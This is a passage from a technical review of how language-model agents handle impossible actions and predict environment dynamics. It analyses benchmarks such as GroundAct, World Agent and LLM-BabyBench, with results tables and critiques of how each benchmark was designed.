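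The same study tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with no training on ALFWorld. It solved only 25 of the 134 games with the true menu in every prompt, although the menu held enough information for a simple script to play perfectly. Chen and Chen don't report how often the model chose actions outside the menu, but if it rarely did, impossible actions can't explain much of the failure.

Constrained output goes further and prevents the model from writing anything except a permitted action. After each token, software rules out every continuation that cannot lead to one by setting its probability to zero. On the key-and-door grid, a reply that starts with "turn" can only continue with "left" or "right".

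Restricting the model to permitted words guarantees a readable reply and an action that exists, but it can distort the choice. Suppose a model gives "turn around" a probability of 0.28, "forward" 0.20, and "turn left" and "turn right" 0.01 each, but "turn around" is not a permitted action. Choosing the most likely permitted word at each step selects "turn" first, because the three actions that start with it total 0.30, and this leaves only "left" or "right" to follow. Scoring whole actions, as SayCan does, would pick "forward".

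### How the treatment of invalid replies changes scores

Benchmarks handle invalid replies differently. BALROG makes a default move and reports the error to the model. ALFWorld responds with "Nothing happens." Hoffmeister and colleagues resend the prompt with a reminder. A harness could also substitute a random move.

These rules can matter more than the model. Take a model that always knows the right move on the nine-step grid but garbles one reply in ten:

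| After a garbled reply, the harness | Success with a limit of 9 steps | Success with a limit of 13 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ends the run | 39% | 39% |
| does nothing and counts the step | 39% | 99% |
| asks again without counting the step | 100% | 100% |

A random move would be right one time in five, which gives a score of 47% with the nine-step limit. So the same model can score from 39% to 100%. A random or default move can do more harm in a game where a wrong step is fatal.

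Error messages also differ in how much information they contain. "Nothing happens" gives no reason for the failure, so the model has to work it out. A message that an object is too heavy to lift includes the reason, and a model can then succeed by trying actions and reading the errors. Some models don't use the message even then, and OdysseyArena also reports agents repeating invalid actions.

### Facts the instruction leaves out

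*GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of impossible actions. The benchmark has 16,592 tasks and 1,500 text-based scenarios, mostly set in laboratories, offices and other workplaces. Language models generated the scenarios, and people checked them. The agent has to work out from the environment whether an action is possible and what it requires. For example, an agent can clean a table only while it holds a cleaning tool, and it can't lift a heavy machine alone.

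The prompt lists the available actions and includes some general advice, such as approaching an object before touching it. In tasks with two agents, one model controls both. The table shows success rates for four of the fifteen models tested.

| Type of task | Example | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Place the red cup on the kitchen table | 95.3% | 96.6% | 89.7% | 40.2% |
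| Explicit collaboration | Agents A and B cooperate to move the heavy table | 92.5% | 90.0% | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| Tool use | Clean the dirty table | 89.9% | 80.0% | 56.4% | 15.4% |
| Attribute reasoning | Move the heaviest box | 55.7% | 77.8% | 57.4% | 22.2% |
| Implicit collaboration | Move the piano | 91.0% | 77.5% | 65.4% | 13.5% |
| Compound reasoning | Clean the heaviest table | 79.4% | 69.2% | 66.7% | 16.5% |
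| Compound collaboration | Cooperatively repair the television | 53.0% | 32.0% | 28.6% | 1.0% |

The headline claim overstates how much success falls when feasibility depends on facts that the instruction leaves out. The claimed success rates are 29 to 53% for such tasks, compared with 85 to 96% when the instruction fully specifies the action. But the lower range matches only compound collaboration, which combines several difficulties, and the instruction in its example even includes an explicit direction to cooperate.

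Implicit collaboration is a cleaner test, since the agents must notice for themselves that an object is too heavy for one of them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.0% on these tasks, against 92.5% when the agents were explicitly instructed to cooperate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 each scored only half a point lower without that instruction. Omitting it made almost no difference for the strongest models, although the prompt still explained how to lift objects together.

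A compound reasoning task such as "clean the heaviest table" requires the same kind of comparison as an attribute reasoning task such as "move the heaviest box", plus a tool. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24 points higher on compound reasoning than on attribute reasoning, and nine of the ten models that the paper treats as frontier models show the same reversal. The attribute tasks probably contain some other difficulty, perhaps in their wording or grading.

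Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, failed a logged run in which two agents had to move a 100 kg sequencing machine and each could lift 9 kg. It sent one agent to grab the machine and received an error stating the machine's weight and the agent's limit. It tried the same grab again, and later declared the task finished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had both agents lift the machine together and completed the task in nine steps. Two agents who can lift 9 kg each shouldn't be able to lift 100 kg, but the simulator allows it, so a model that took the numbers literally could have concluded that the task was impossible.

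Wang and colleagues also gave models the complete environment graph, which describes the rooms, the objects and their properties, so that the models no longer had to explore. This raised Qwen2.5-72B's success on tool use from 56.4% to 84.0%, so many of its earlier failures had evidently come from not finding the tool. But its success on implicit collaboration fell from 65.4% to 42.5%, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 63.0% to 54.0%. Results for attribute reasoning were mixed.

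The researchers think the extra facts obscured the one that mattered, the object's weight. This is plausible, but a complete graph also makes the prompt much longer, and they didn't compare it with an equally long prompt full of irrelevant text.

Training on good solutions helped unevenly too. It raised the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.6% to 76.3% on direct commands, but only from 1.5% to 5.5% on implicit collaboration.

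### Invalid actions in 2026 models

Strong models now make almost no format errors. *GameWorld* (2026) tested 13 models on 170 tasks in 34 browser games. The models saw screenshots and replied with tool calls, which are commands in a fixed format. The benchmark counts unreadable replies and replies that call nonexistent actions separately, and the invalid rate below is their sum.

| Model | Invalid replies | Tasks completed |
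|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.0% | 18.8% |
| GLM-4.6V | 8.3% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.0% | 13.5% |

In *GameWorld*, a person new to the games completed 55.3% of the tasks under the same limit as the models, 100 actions per task. GLM-4.6V had by far the most invalid replies but did slightly better than Qwen3-VL-235B, which had almost none. So the format of their replies is not the main thing holding these models back. The low scores also don't show that the models chose impossible actions, because the games demand good vision and timing and the benchmark doesn't count impossible actions.

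Other work from 2026 suggests that impossible actions remain a problem. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) names actions with unmet preconditions and loops of unproductive actions as two recurring failures. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) counted the actions by GPT-4.1-mini agents that two text-based environments rejected. Agents with an explicit model of the objects had the fewest rejections. A few tasks had very many rejections, perhaps because agents sometimes get stuck repeating a rejected action.

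Preventing impossible actions depends largely on the agent having the right information when it acts. *ACCORD* (2026) calls a context "action-ready" if it shows what the action needs and nothing in it conflicts with the action. The method built on this idea raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate in ALFWorld from 80.7% to 88.1%. Grounding begins to overlap with world modelling here, because an agent that can predict that "toggle" will fail without the key already knows part of how the environment works.

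GroundAct can't show how much impossible actions matter in long tasks. Its reference solutions average 9.1 steps and never exceed 25, so a typical task is about as long as the key-and-door example. If Claude Opus 4.6's 91% on implicit collaboration reflected a constant error rate over nine steps, its success rate would fall to 50% at about 66 steps, but no task in the benchmark is long enough to check this. The benchmark also doesn't vary the length of a task while keeping its hidden facts the same. An agent can also fail a long task without taking an invalid action. On the key-and-door grid, for example, it could keep choosing "turn left", which is always possible, until it runs out of steps.

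## Experiments on how hard the world is to model

A valid action can still do something the model didn't predict. To test for this, researchers give a model a state and an action and ask it to predict the next state.

Researchers can make the environment harder to predict and see whether accuracy falls. They could add cells to a grid, make a lock jam at random, cover part of the map with fog, or leave what "toggle" does out of the prompt. Size, chance, hidden information and unstated rules all add to world-model complexity, which is how much an agent must know or infer to predict its environment.

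Complexity can also hurt an agent that predicts well, since fog, for example, forces it to search for the key.

### Predicting moves on an empty grid

In *Foundation Models as World Models*, Remo Sasso and colleagues tested prediction and action in the same small environment. An agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a 5 by 5 grid and moves up, down, left or right, though a move off the grid has no effect. Its state is its coordinates, [x, y]. One cell holds a reward of 1. The agent has 2n² steps on a grid n cells wide, so 50 steps here.

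Each model had to predict the result of every move from every cell, a total of 25 × 4 = 100 transitions. A detailed prompt gave the rules, such as that "right" adds one to x. A minimal prompt gave only the coordinates of two opposite corners, so the model had to infer the rest. Each prompt also had a version that asked for the reward.

| Model | Detailed rules | Detailed rules, plus reward | Minimal rules | Minimal rules, plus reward |
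|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 13% | 12% | 22% | 4% |
| Gemma 7B | 40% | 32% | 28% | 31% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 84% | 82% | 58% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 94% | 89% | 88% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 96% |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the best two already made no mistakes when the prompt stated the rules. Simulation is also close to saturated in LLM-BabyBench, another gridworld benchmark. The detailed prompt printed in the paper mistakenly requires coordinates lower than n − 1, which would rule out the top row and the right-hand column. Either this is a typo in the paper or the models ignored the line and followed the usual grid rules instead.

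The mistakes clustered at the edges of the grid. Models mostly predicted correctly that a move off the grid does nothing, but sometimes wrongly predicted the same for other moves from that cell. In the middle of the bottom row, for example, a model might treat "right" as blocked when only "down" is. In other cases, a model changed the wrong coordinate.

Larger grids, which have more states but no new rules, were no harder. On a 16 by 16 grid, GPT-4 still scored 100% with the detailed prompt, and GPT-3.5's score with the minimal prompt rose from 89% to 96%. GPT-3.5 probably improved because edge cells make up 64% of the small grid but only 23% of the large one. If it made mistakes only in edge cells, and at the same rate on both grids, its error rate would fall from 11% to 4%, which matches the result.

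The models had more trouble with chance. The researchers asked each model to pick 1,000 cells at random, and none came close to choosing all cells equally often. When they asked for a 1 with probability 0.6 and a 0 otherwise, GPT-4 gave a 1 in 75% of its answers and GPT-3.5 in 85%. With a probability of 0.8, the figures were 92% and 97%. A simulator with this fault makes likely events too common. But the experiment doesn't test whether a model can allow for random outcomes when it chooses an action. An agent needs to do that, and it rarely needs to produce random outcomes itself.

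### Finding a hidden goal

The same models then acted in the grid. The prompt described the grid and listed every past move and position. In one version, the reward was in the top-right corner and the prompt gave its location. In the other, the reward was in a random cell each run and the prompt did not give its location. The table gives success rates over 100 runs.

| Model | Known goal, action only | Hidden goal, action only | Hidden goal, plan first |
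|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0% | 13% | 13% |
| Gemma 7B | 0% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 100% | 68% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 43% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 70% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 100% | 68% | 86% |

Reaching the known corner takes four moves up and four moves right, in any order. An agent that chose "up" or "right" at random each step would almost certainly get there within 50 steps. This helps explain how Gemini 1.0 succeeded every time despite mispredicting at least 16% of single moves. It also received its new position after each move, so a wrong prediction did little harm. The two Gemma models got stuck in the first row or column.

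A simple search was enough to find the hidden goal. An agent that sweeps the grid row by row visits every cell in 24 moves, less than half the limit. GPT-4 had predicted all 100 transitions correctly, and its prompt listed every cell it had visited, but even with its best prompt it missed the goal in 16 runs out of 100. Since the goal was equally likely to be anywhere, its 84% success rate means GPT-4 typically covered about 21 of the 25 cells in time. In the example runs, agents tended to get stuck in one region. These results are good evidence that GPT-4 explored poorly despite having an accurate world model.

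The researchers also used GPT-4 as a simulator in which other agents could practise. When the goal was known, a reinforcement-learning agent learned the best route in only 1,500 simulated steps, and the route worked in the real grid without further training. When the goal was hidden, an agent with memory practised for a million simulated steps, and GPT-4 picked the goal's location before each run. The researchers stored and reused GPT-4's answers, so all this practice required at most 2,500 different questions about moves (25 cells × 4 moves × 25 possible goals).

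After the simulated practice, the second agent searched most of the grid. It then learned to search all of it with much less practice in the real environment than an agent that started from scratch. GPT-4's predictions were therefore good enough to teach another agent to search, even though GPT-4's choice of goals was lopsided. These results don't show that simulation alone would have been enough, because GPT-4 also covered most of the grid when acting directly, and the trained agent needed real practice to cover the rest.

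### Prediction and skill in Wordle

A year earlier, Klissarov and colleagues had suggested that poor prediction is one reason language models act badly. They compared GPT-4o, which chose actions directly, with reinforcement-learning agents that learned from a language model's preferences. The four environments were MiniWob-Hard (short tasks on web pages), Wordle (a word puzzle), NetHack (a long dungeon game with a mostly hidden map) and MetaWorld (a simulated robot arm).

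The agents learned from preferences as follows:

1. A language model sees two observations from the environment and picks the one that shows more progress. Llama 3 did this for text and PaliGemma for images.
2. The researchers fit a reward function r to these choices. It gives the probability of preferring o₁ to o₂ as exp(r(o₁)) / (exp(r(o₁)) + exp(r(o₂))).
3. Reinforcement learning trains an agent on this reward alone, without the environment's own.

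GPT-4o matched these agents in MiniWob-Hard and did poorly in the other three environments. It was given worked examples and used step-by-step reasoning and rounds of self-criticism, so this was not a zero-shot test. The comparison still favours the trained agents, because they could practise and GPT-4o could not. In NetHack, the set-up also divides the reward by the cube of the number of times the agent has seen an observation, which pushes it towards new places.

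To look for the cause, Klissarov and colleagues gave the model two-choice questions. In one type, the model saw an observation and an action, and chose which of two observations came next. In the other, it saw two successive observations and chose which of two actions came between them. One option was correct and the other was random, so guessing would score 50%. The model did fairly poorly on both. When it had to write out the next observation, it was right 65% of the time in MiniWob-Hard, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack.

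The researchers think this could explain GPT-4o's limited performance in MiniWob-Hard, NetHack and MetaWorld. MiniWob-Hard is an odd example, because GPT-4o did as well as the trained agents there. The NetHack score is hard to interpret, because an exact prediction can depend on parts of the dungeon that the player has not seen.

Wordle doesn't fit the explanation, and the researchers acknowledge that other factors must be involved. The player guesses a hidden word, and the game colours each letter to show whether it is in the word and in the right place. The prompt states these short rules and lists the possible words. If the model knew the hidden word, it could easily work out the colours.

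A perfect player would also fail to predict the colours much of the time. Suppose four words are left, and a certain guess would produce a different colouring for each. The player has only a one in four chance of predicting the result, but the guess is excellent because the result will identify the word. A guess with a fully predictable result reveals nothing. Low accuracy at predicting the next observation therefore does not show that a player misunderstands the game. To play Wordle well, a player must choose informative guesses, which is a form of exploration.

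The preference experiments support this reading. The researchers wrote a program that plays Wordle almost optimally and used it to estimate the value of positions. The reward from the language model's preferences correlated almost perfectly with those values. So a language model could tell good positions from bad ones, although a different model had played badly.

They also tried a version called Eldrow, which changes the meaning of the colours. The preferences then matched good play very poorly, but adding hints about the new rules to the prompt restored the match.

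### Verifying, proposing and planning

Poor play can come from bad predictions or from bad choices between well-predicted outcomes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*, tried to separate the two. They used 31 text games with tasks such as washing clothes and forging a key. The prompts included the rules for objects, actions and scoring. The researchers wrote a program that solves each game, and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in three ways:

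- In policy verification, the real game runs the first part of a correct solution and the model simulates the rest. The model must get three things right: the score, whether the game is over and whether the player has won.
- In action proposal, the model suggests up to ten actions at each step of the solution, out of roughly 800. It succeeds if the solution's next action is among them.
- In policy planning, the model takes over partway through and both chooses actions and predicts their results, without seeing the real game. The researchers then run its plan in the game.

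Verification became less accurate as the model simulated a larger share of the solution, which suggests that errors built up. Planning also got worse over longer stretches, and its results varied more from game to game. GPT-4o generally did better than GPT-4o-mini, especially in games that required specialised knowledge.

The number of steps was a weak guide to difficulty. Some long games were easy, while in others the models almost always failed at one or two particular steps. For example, a ten-step task with 99% accuracy on nine steps and 20% on the other has an 18% chance of success, while a 30-step task with 99% accuracy on every step has a 74% chance. The simple formula for compounding error doesn't account for such differences between steps.

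GPT-4o's ten suggestions included the right action almost every time in most games. Yang and colleagues conclude that planning failed because the model committed too early to one action at critical steps, not because it lacked knowledge. That conclusion goes a bit far, because narrowing 800 actions to ten takes some knowledge, but picking the right one of the ten may take knowledge the model lacks.

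The tests are also easier than real play. The model always makes its suggestions from a position on a correct path, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. The verification test includes only correct solutions, so a model that always predicted victory would get two of the three answers right. Both models did worst on the remaining answer, the score. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models would reject a failing plan, which is what a planner needs most from a simulator.

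### Rules that the prompt leaves out

The text games came with their rules. In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without explicit rules. Their benchmark includes six simulated worlds that keep changing even when the agent does nothing. The prompt gives the rules explicitly in one version and only in general terms in the other. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed changes and predicted changes that don't happen. A prediction counts only if the new value is exactly right.

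| Model | Explicit rules, no feedback | General description, no feedback | General description, feedback after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

Removing the explicit rules lowered scores far more here than on the empty grid, where GPT-4 lost only four points. Grids usually work the same way, so a model can fill in the missing rules from its training. Chen and colleagues argue that the models rely on the text of the rules and haven't truly mastered the dynamics. But a general description may not contain enough information for an exact answer. If a prompt says that a fire burns down without giving the rate, nobody can calculate how much wood is left after an hour.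 The models still predicted moderately well which rules would take effect, scoring from 0.28 to 0.50.

Prediction also got worse over time when the models received no feedback. With explicit rules, the average score fell from 0.68 at the start of a run to 0.44 at the end. With general descriptions, it fell from 0.27 to 0.04. When the models saw the true changes after each step, it fell only from 0.43 to 0.39. None of the eight models scored above 0.25 when predicting the world 48 time units ahead.

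A closed-loop agent therefore avoids much of the drift, but an agent that simulates a long plan before acting does not. To avoid this drift, some researchers have models write the rules as code, so that a program can do the simulating. The eight models tested included four "Flash" models and none from Anthropic, so stronger models might drift less.

### Learning to simulate structured and open-ended worlds

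A model that lacks the rules might learn them from experience. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on records of agents in five text environments. ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and TextWorld (text adventures) are structured, with a limited set of states and fixed rules. WebShop (a simulated shopping site) and StableToolBench (calls to software tools) are open-ended. The table shows how often a model's prediction of the next state matched the real one exactly.

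| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 45% | 41% | 0.4% | 57% | 0% |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 35% | 13% | 9% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67% | 49% | 44% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, zero-shot | 65% | 57% | 18% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77% | 73% | 49% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% | 48.9% |

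The amount of training data and the model size that a simulator needed depended on the environment. In the structured environments, accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 recorded runs, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters was large enough to capture most of the dynamics. In WebShop, accuracy kept improving up to about 70,000 runs, which is the number the researchers collected by default, so more data might have helped. In StableToolBench, accuracy was still improving at 160,000 samples. Larger models kept doing better in both of these open-ended environments.

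To test longer simulations, Li and colleagues let agents act inside the trained simulator and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agents' success rate when acting directly in the real environment. With Qwen2.5-7B as the simulator, this ratio averaged 96% in ALFWorld, 91% in SciWorld and 92% in TextWorld, but only 67% in WebShop.

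WebShop was hard to simulate mainly because of its search results. A simulator can learn that clicking "search" brings up a list of products, but it can't predict which products the shop has. When the researchers started the simulation with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%, so the shop's remaining rules were apparently quite easy to simulate.

Hidden information may also account for some of the difference between structured and open-ended environments. The simulator received a full description of the starting state in ALFWorld and SciWorld, but not in the other three environments. TextWorld, one of those three, is structured, but the trained models reached only about 71% accuracy there. Exact matching also lowers that score because it counts a correct prediction in different words as wrong.

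The simulators were less reliable with agents that behaved unlike those in the training data. One SciWorld simulator learned only from GPT-4o's runs, and GPT-4o-mini's ratio with it was 49%. Training on runs from a mixture of agents raised this to 81%. A model that is accurate about what competent agents do may therefore predict poorly what happens after a strange mistake.

### What accurate prediction buys

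Results from Li and colleagues suggest that prediction isn't the main obstacle, because two models with similar accuracy at predicting ALFWorld's next states had very different success rates when acting in it. With three examples, GPT-4o-mini predicted 64% of next states exactly and GPT-5 predicted 67%. When they acted, GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 8% of tasks and GPT-5 on 91%.

Exact matching is a crude measure, but a more careful experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B to predict the next observation in ALFWorld. The first was rewarded for matching the true next observation. The second was rewarded for matching a real observation from some other step, so it learned false predictions. The third was rewarded by coin flip. The researchers then gave the models a list of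 possible actions and had them act.

| Training reward | Correct predictions | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts | Failed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46% | 11% | 56% | 63% |
| True next observation | 57% | 37% | 84% | 19% |
| Observation from another step | 27% | 35% | 83% | 14% |
| Coin flip | 53% | 30% | 87% | 20% |

Training on false observations instead of true ones more than halved prediction accuracy but lowered the success rate by less than three percentage points. Most of the improvement from training must therefore have come from something other than accurate prediction. All three trained versions had far fewer failed actions, and the share of their steps spent in loops fell from 25% to 2–3%. Without the list of actions, the version trained on true observations succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 14–15% for the other two.

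It isn't obvious why random rewards should help. Che and colleagues found that the trained models compared more candidate actions and revised their choices more often, but this describes the effect without explaining it. The untrained model was so weak that getting its actions accepted probably mattered more than foresight. A stronger model might gain more from better predictions.

Accurate prediction helps when an agent can't undo an action. A purchase in WebShop ends the run, so Li and colleagues let agents check each purchase in the trained simulator first. With up to four checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 61% to 65%, GPT-5's from 51% to 54% and GPT-4-turbo's from 18% to 27%. More checks didn't always help. GPT-5 gained only half a percentage point with up to 50 checks.

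An agent must also use the predictions available to it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that agents with access to a simulator rarely chose to call it, and that having access did not reliably improve their results.

An agent trained in an inaccurate simulator can learn behaviour that fails in the real environment. In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in the public WebShop simulator from Li and colleagues. After 120 updates it succeeded on 51.5% of real tasks, while an agent trained in the real environment reached 65%. The simulator's mistakes were mostly false successes, where it accepted purchases that the real shop counted as wrong. These rose from 37 to 131 per 1,024 runs between updates 30 and 75, as the agent drifted towards behaviour that the simulator wrongly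 rewarded. GPT-4's simulation of the empty grid had no such mistakes.

Overall accuracy also weights every prediction equally, whether or not it matters to the task. An agent can mispredict the contents of every drawer it never needs to open and still finish its task. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) describes a method that prompts an agent to state what it is unsure about and builds its training around those points. This consistently led to better results than training the agent to predict whatever comes next. The finding is consistent with the text games, where a few steps were decisive and one wrong prediction could matter more than dozens of right ones.

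Accurate prediction helps most when an agent must take an irreversible action or plan many steps without feedback, and much less when the agent can see the result of each move and correct its mistakes. A wrong world model is therefore a weak explanation for failure in small closed-loop tasks with stated rules, where even 2023 models predicted the results of moves almost perfectly.

Complexity makes a world harder to predict and to explore, but features such as size and chance contribute in different ways. Size mainly affects exploration. GPT-4 could predict single moves as well on a 16 by 16 grid as on a 5 by 5 one, but searching the whole grid for a hidden goal takes at least 255 moves on the larger grid and 24 on the smaller one. The experiment didn't test hidden goals on the larger grid. The evidence on chance is more limited, since it mostly concerns whether models can generate random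 outcomes.

Hidden information and unstated rules make predictions worse, and often the only remedy is to look for the missing information or try an action and see what happens.

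## Gridworld tests that separate simulating from planning

When a prompt gives the whole map and every rule, an agent can't fail for lack of information about the environment. *LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) uses grids like this to compare how well models simulate a plan and how well they write one. The October 2026 version tests seven models.

The benchmark turns BabyAI, a set of MiniGrid levels with short instructions such as "go to the red ball", into text. The prompt gives the agent's position and direction, the coordinates of every object, and six actions, which are the five from the key-and-door example plus "drop". It contains no worked examples, but the model may reason in writing before it answers. There are three tasks:

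- Predict gives a sequence of actions and asks for the agent's final position and direction.
- Plan asks for a sequence of actions that takes the agent to a red ball in a room full of other objects.
- Decompose gives a longer mission and asks for a list of subgoals, such as going next to a certain cell or opening the door ahead.

OmniBot, a program that can solve every level, provides near-shortest plans for comparison. Each model made three attempts at 320 instances of each task. The table gives single-attempt success rates, with lengths counted in actions.

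| Model | Predict, all | Predict, 26 or more | Plan, all | Plan, 21–30 | Plan, over 30 | 50% horizon for Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 98% | 93% | 75% | 60% | 36% | about 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 77% | 77% | 48% | 22% | about 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 74% | 71% | 45% | 13% | about 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 47% | 32% | 8% | 6% | about 9 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 68% | 18% | 17% | 0% | 2% | under 7 |
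| Qwen2.5-72B | 66% | 14% | 5% | 0% | 0% | under 7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 55% | 5% | 7% | 0% | 0% | under 7 |

Every model was much better at saying where a long sequence leads than at writing one that leads to the ball.

Success at planning also falls faster than the formula for compounding error predicts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a valid plan 93% of the time when OmniBot's plan had 11 to 15 actions. A constant error rate per action would give about 81% at 37 actions, a typical length for the longest group, but the actual rate for that group was 22%. Each action seems harder to get right in a longer plan, as one would expect if the difficulty lies in finding a route.

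Larger grids are harder partly because they need longer plans. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from nearly 100% on 8 by 8 grids to 61% on 32 by 32 grids. Even when all grids were 16 by 16, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 97% of the tasks in the third with the shortest solutions and 38% in the third with the longest. With 120 extra objects in the room, Claude Opus 4.6 did better on a 32 by 32 grid (80%) than on a 24 by 24 grid (48%), presumably because the larger room left more space to get past them.

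### Corridor planning

The two Claude models write out their working, which suggests how they look for a route:

1. Work out how far away the ball is in each direction.
2. Propose an L-shaped corridor, with two straight runs joined by a turn.
3. Go through the list of objects to see whether any of them lies in the corridor.
4. If one does, shift the corridor by a row or a column and check again.
5. Submit the first corridor that looks clear.

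The procedure works on the first grid below and fails on the second.

```
      Grid 1                     Grid 2

    0 1 2 3 4 5 6              0 1 2 3 4 5 6
0   A _ _ _ _ _ _          0   _ _ _ _ _ _ _
1   _ _ _ o _ _ _          1   _ o o o o o _
2   _ o _ _ _ _ o          2   _ _ A _ _ o G
3   _ _ _ _ o _ _          3   _ o o o o o _
4   _ _ _ _ _ _ G          4   _ _ _ _ _ _ _

A agent    G goal    o object in the way
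```

On Grid 1, the first corridor runs right along row 0 and down column 6, where it meets an object. Going down column 5 instead gives a clear route of ten moves (ignoring turns), and no route is shorter. On Grid 2, the goal is only four cells to the right, but every route that starts in that direction is a dead end. The agent has to go left first, so someone who tries only corridors towards the goal will never propose the shortest route, which takes 12 moves.

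This would explain why the plans tend to be either near-optimal or invalid. A route along a clear corridor towards the goal is about as short as possible, but when no corridor is clear, the procedure can't fall back on a longer route. Claude Opus 4.6's valid plans were nearly as short as OmniBot's on every size of grid, even as fewer of its plans were valid.

Short valid plans are only weak evidence for this account. A model that searched thoroughly until it ran out of tokens would also return either a short plan or none, and the grids a model solves are likely to be the ones with easy routes. A better test is to sort the grids by detour, the number of extra actions OmniBot's plan needs compared with the shortest possible plan in an empty room.

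| Detour in actions | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Llama-4-Maverick | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 88% | 99% | 96% | 53% | 32% | 13% |
| 4–8 | 69% | 69% | 56% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 9–16 | 39% | 17% | 18% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 17 or more | 29% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Claude models almost always found a route when it was nearly direct and almost never when it required a long detour, which fits the corridor account well. But grids with long detours also need long plans, and Malek and colleagues don't separate the effect of detours from that of plan length. Kimi-K2.5 returns little text beyond its answer, so its procedure is unknown.

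The failures don't seem to come from a lack of checking. On the largest grids, Claude Opus 4.6 used the word "block" an average of 7.9 times in failed replies and 2.5 times in successful ones. In its working, the model kept no record of the routes it had ruled out, so it had nothing to go back to when the simple corridors failed. Malek and colleagues predict that supplying such a record would help and that asking for more careful checking would not, but they haven't tested this. They based their account of the procedure on one reply read in full, and used a model to help check that account against other replies.

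### Missing doors in longer missions

In Decompose, OmniBot carries out the model's subgoals and can add its own when it meets an obstacle. The comprehension rate is the share of missions completed when OmniBot may add any number of subgoals, and the precision rate is the share completed with none added.

| Model | Comprehension, all missions | Precision, all missions | Precision, 1–2 subgoals | Precision, 5–6 | Precision, 10 or more | Comprehension, 10 or more |
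|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 60% | 92% | 21% | 0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 85% | 72% | 95% | 59% | 0% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 52% | 90% | 7% | 0% | 56% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 82% | 47% | 86% | 6% | 0% | 53% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 81% | 41% | 78% | 1% | 0% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 55% | 78% | 19% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76% | 36% | 69% | 1% | 0% | 53% |

On long missions, the models mostly left out steps that the instruction didn't mention. On a map with nine doors, one mission was to open a red door and visit the blue door before collecting a green key. GPT-5.4 wrote five subgoals, and the only door it opened was the red one. OmniBot had to add 11 more, including opening three other doors on the way. Across all missions with ten or more subgoals, the models supplied only 23% of the necessary door openings and 39% of the "drop" subgoals, which an agent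 needs when it moves an object out of its path.

These omissions make the drafts less useful. Kimi-K2.5's drafts saved OmniBot 96% of its work on missions with one or two subgoals, but only 38% on those with ten or more.

The two rates measure understanding and planning imperfectly. A model can score well on comprehension by rewording the instruction without using the map. Precision depends partly on the fact that OmniBot puts down any object it has picked up, even if the mission doesn't require it. The 0% figures come from only 19 missions.

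The prompt was ambiguous too. It described one subgoal as going next to the cell (x, y), where (x, y) was meant to be the object's own cell. Claude Opus 4.6 often gave the free cell beside the object instead, so the agent stopped one cell too far away and tried to open a door that wasn't in front of it. On missions to open a door, the model succeeded 93% of the time when it used the intended meaning and 6% when it didn't. Among attempts that used the intended meaning, it had the highest comprehension rate of the seven models.

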